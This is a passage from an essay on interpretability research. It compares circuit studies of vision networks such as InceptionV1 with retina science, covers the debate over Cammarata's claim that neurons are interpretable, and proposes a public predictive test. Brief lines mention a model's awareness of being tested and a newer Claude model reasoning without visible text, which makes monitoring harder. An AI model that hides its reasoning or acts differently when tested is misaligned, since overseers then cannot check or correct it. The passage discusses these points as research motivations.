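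| 2026 | Cammarata | InceptionV1 and updated versions | Neurons |

Researchers changed the parts they used to describe circuits as well as the networks they studied, and the change of parts probably did more harm to cumulative work. A list of connections between attention heads in ViT-B can neither confirm nor contradict the arcs of weights in InceptionV1. Researchers mostly carried over methods. Żukowska and colleagues took their method from work on language models, where researchers had settled on connections as the parts of a circuit while vision researchers still used neurons, filters or features. Comparing this method with other search methods shows which one finds smaller or more accurate circuits, but does not test an earlier explanation of the network.

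The rows for InceptionV1 show that researchers who keep studying the same network can build on or challenge earlier findings. Gorton could look for the missing curve detectors because earlier researchers had published which orientations the known ones covered. Cammarata could re-examine the unit that responds to cats and cars, for which Olah and colleagues, including Cammarata, had found no common feature in 2020. Cammarata now thinks the unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report. Anyone with the network's file can test the two accounts by giving it a drawing of a plain V, without fur or metal, which should excite the unit if Cammarata is right.

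Retina researchers changed specimens too, from cats to salamanders, monkeys and mice. They lost less by switching because the main circuits recur across species, so a result from one animal was at least a good first guess about another. Similarly, the more features and circuits recur across vision networks, the less researchers lose by switching between them.

One remedy is to study a series of related networks. Cammarata changed InceptionV1's design while keeping its size and training data the same, and separately varied its size over a 300-fold range, which biologists can't do with a retina. Researchers could use such a series to find out which parts of an explanation still hold when the design changes, instead of starting again with each new model.

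### How complete an account to aim for

Cammarata makes the most optimistic case for a complete account. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata finds that 99 to 100 per cent are in the updated version, which he calls the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He blames the original's design and weak tools for the earlier difficulty, and concludes that researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second network to separate their features.

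This is encouraging for vision, but being able to name many of a network's neurons does not yet give us a standard model. If we know only that a neuron responds to sports cars, we can't predict how strongly it will respond to one in fog, or say which earlier units make it respond. Cammarata also redesigned the network. That need not be a weakness, since biologists often choose a convenient animal, but we don't know how much of the explanation applies to networks that other people built for other reasons.

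The essay's figures for language models are less clear-cut. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how one treats weak activity and what counts as a single job, and presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

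Other researchers were sceptical. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch. The report also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top-tier models. Hilton's figure is hard to assess because specialists have no agreed way to measure how much of a network they understand. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, also disputes Cammarata's claim.

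Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already argued for a more modest goal in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why their team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main aim. They now choose problems whose solutions would directly help make advanced AI safe, and measure their progress by results on test tasks. They believe this approach has already proved more promising. Their motivating example comes from Anthropic, where researchers steered a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to make it less aware of being tested.

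A partial account can be enough for such purposes. The introduction to Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with Nanda suggests that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help when combined with other techniques. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give an example, also from language models, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They used individual neurons to detect harmful text without needing an account of the whole network. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

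Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Its main aim used to be to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who can only read its text may miss more. Lindsey, too, is writing about language models rather than vision networks.

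These teams changed their priorities because of urgent problems with current models, so their decisions are weak evidence that a shared model of vision networks is impossible. The decisions do make it less likely that either team will build one soon. Retina researchers took decades to identify the subunits, and a team that planned 18 months ahead would have had little reason to persist. AI agents could shorten the work. Cammarata hopes to use them to run many experiments, and his colleagues at Goodfire have already used them to describe neurons.

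A deeper doubt is whether large networks have compact explanations at all. The Goodfire researchers silenced all but the most active neurons in one language model, keeping about 7.8 per cent of those in the parts of the network chosen for each word or word fragment, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 language models needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew. But the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so a neuron-by-neuron explanation of a single prediction would be far longer.

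This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to list every part that contributes to an output. It is less serious for a standard model, whose length depends on how many different rules there are, not how many parts follow them. A larger retina has more ganglion cells but not necessarily more types. The explanation of a large network might also grow slowly if most of the extra neurons were variations on a few families, as rotated curve detectors are, but no short account would work if each neuron had its own rule. We can't tell which is true from the neuron counts, which come only from language models.

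### A test that would count

Researchers could settle part of the argument with a public test. They would first choose a network that anyone can download and agree on which layers the model has to cover. Modellers would submit their model as a program before a separate group chose new images and changes to the weights. That group would then try them on the network and compare the results with the program's predictions.

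The rules would have to limit the program's length, because otherwise someone could submit the network itself and get a perfect score. As in retinal experiments, the images should include some that leave the units silent. Scoring would be easier than for the retina, where responses vary between repeats of the same stimulus. A network gives the same output every time it is given the same image, so any prediction error would come from the model.

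Weight edits test whether the model gets the mechanism right. In the made-up curve detector described earlier, three matching inputs have a weight of +1 and three opposed inputs have a weight of −1. Suppose the scorers weaken the opposed weights to −*k*. A curve facing the wrong way then produces 0.6 − 3*k*, so the quantitative model predicts that the unit will stay silent until *k* falls below 0.2, when more than four-fifths of the inhibition is gone. Someone who knew only that opposed curves inhibit the unit might expect it to start responding as soon as the inhibition weakened.

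The scorers should grade the change that an edit causes, rather than the response after it:

score = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the real change for each image, ĉ is the predicted change, and c̄ is the average real change. Suppose a unit's responses to three images are 10, 5 and 0 before an edit, and 9, 5 and 1 after it. A model that ignored the edit would predict 10, 5 and 0. It would score 1 − 2/32, or about 0.94, if graded on the final responses, but 0 if graded on the changes, which are −1, 0 and 1.

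A last stage could use a second network, trained from new random weights. The modellers could adjust a few of their program's parameters but not its form. This would show whether they had modelled vision networks in general or only the first network.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran something close to parts of this test on a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A second model, given only a description, predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage when the alternative was random text. The researchers also removed neurons and replaced their strong activity with values simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. They also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly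 than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

These are real predictions, and the last is especially demanding. But random text is an easy alternative to rule out, and the simulation covered only strong activity. The same group both produced and scored the descriptions. Each description covers one neuron, so even a perfect set would be more like a catalogue than a model with a few parameters.

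Other projects cover different parts of the test. *The openretina Project* provides shared recordings and trained models for the retina, but does not yet include circuit models. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could predict which new images excite a unit, but not how strongly. Olah and colleagues planned to test their account of the dog-head circuit by editing its weights.

The hand-built curve circuit would be a natural first entry. Its program already exists, InceptionV1 is public, and the drawn curves used in 2021 could serve as practice images. The circuit would probably lose points on coloured and textured images, where its units do worse than the originals. Researchers could then see how much they had to add to the program to match the originals, and whether it was still short enough to reason about.
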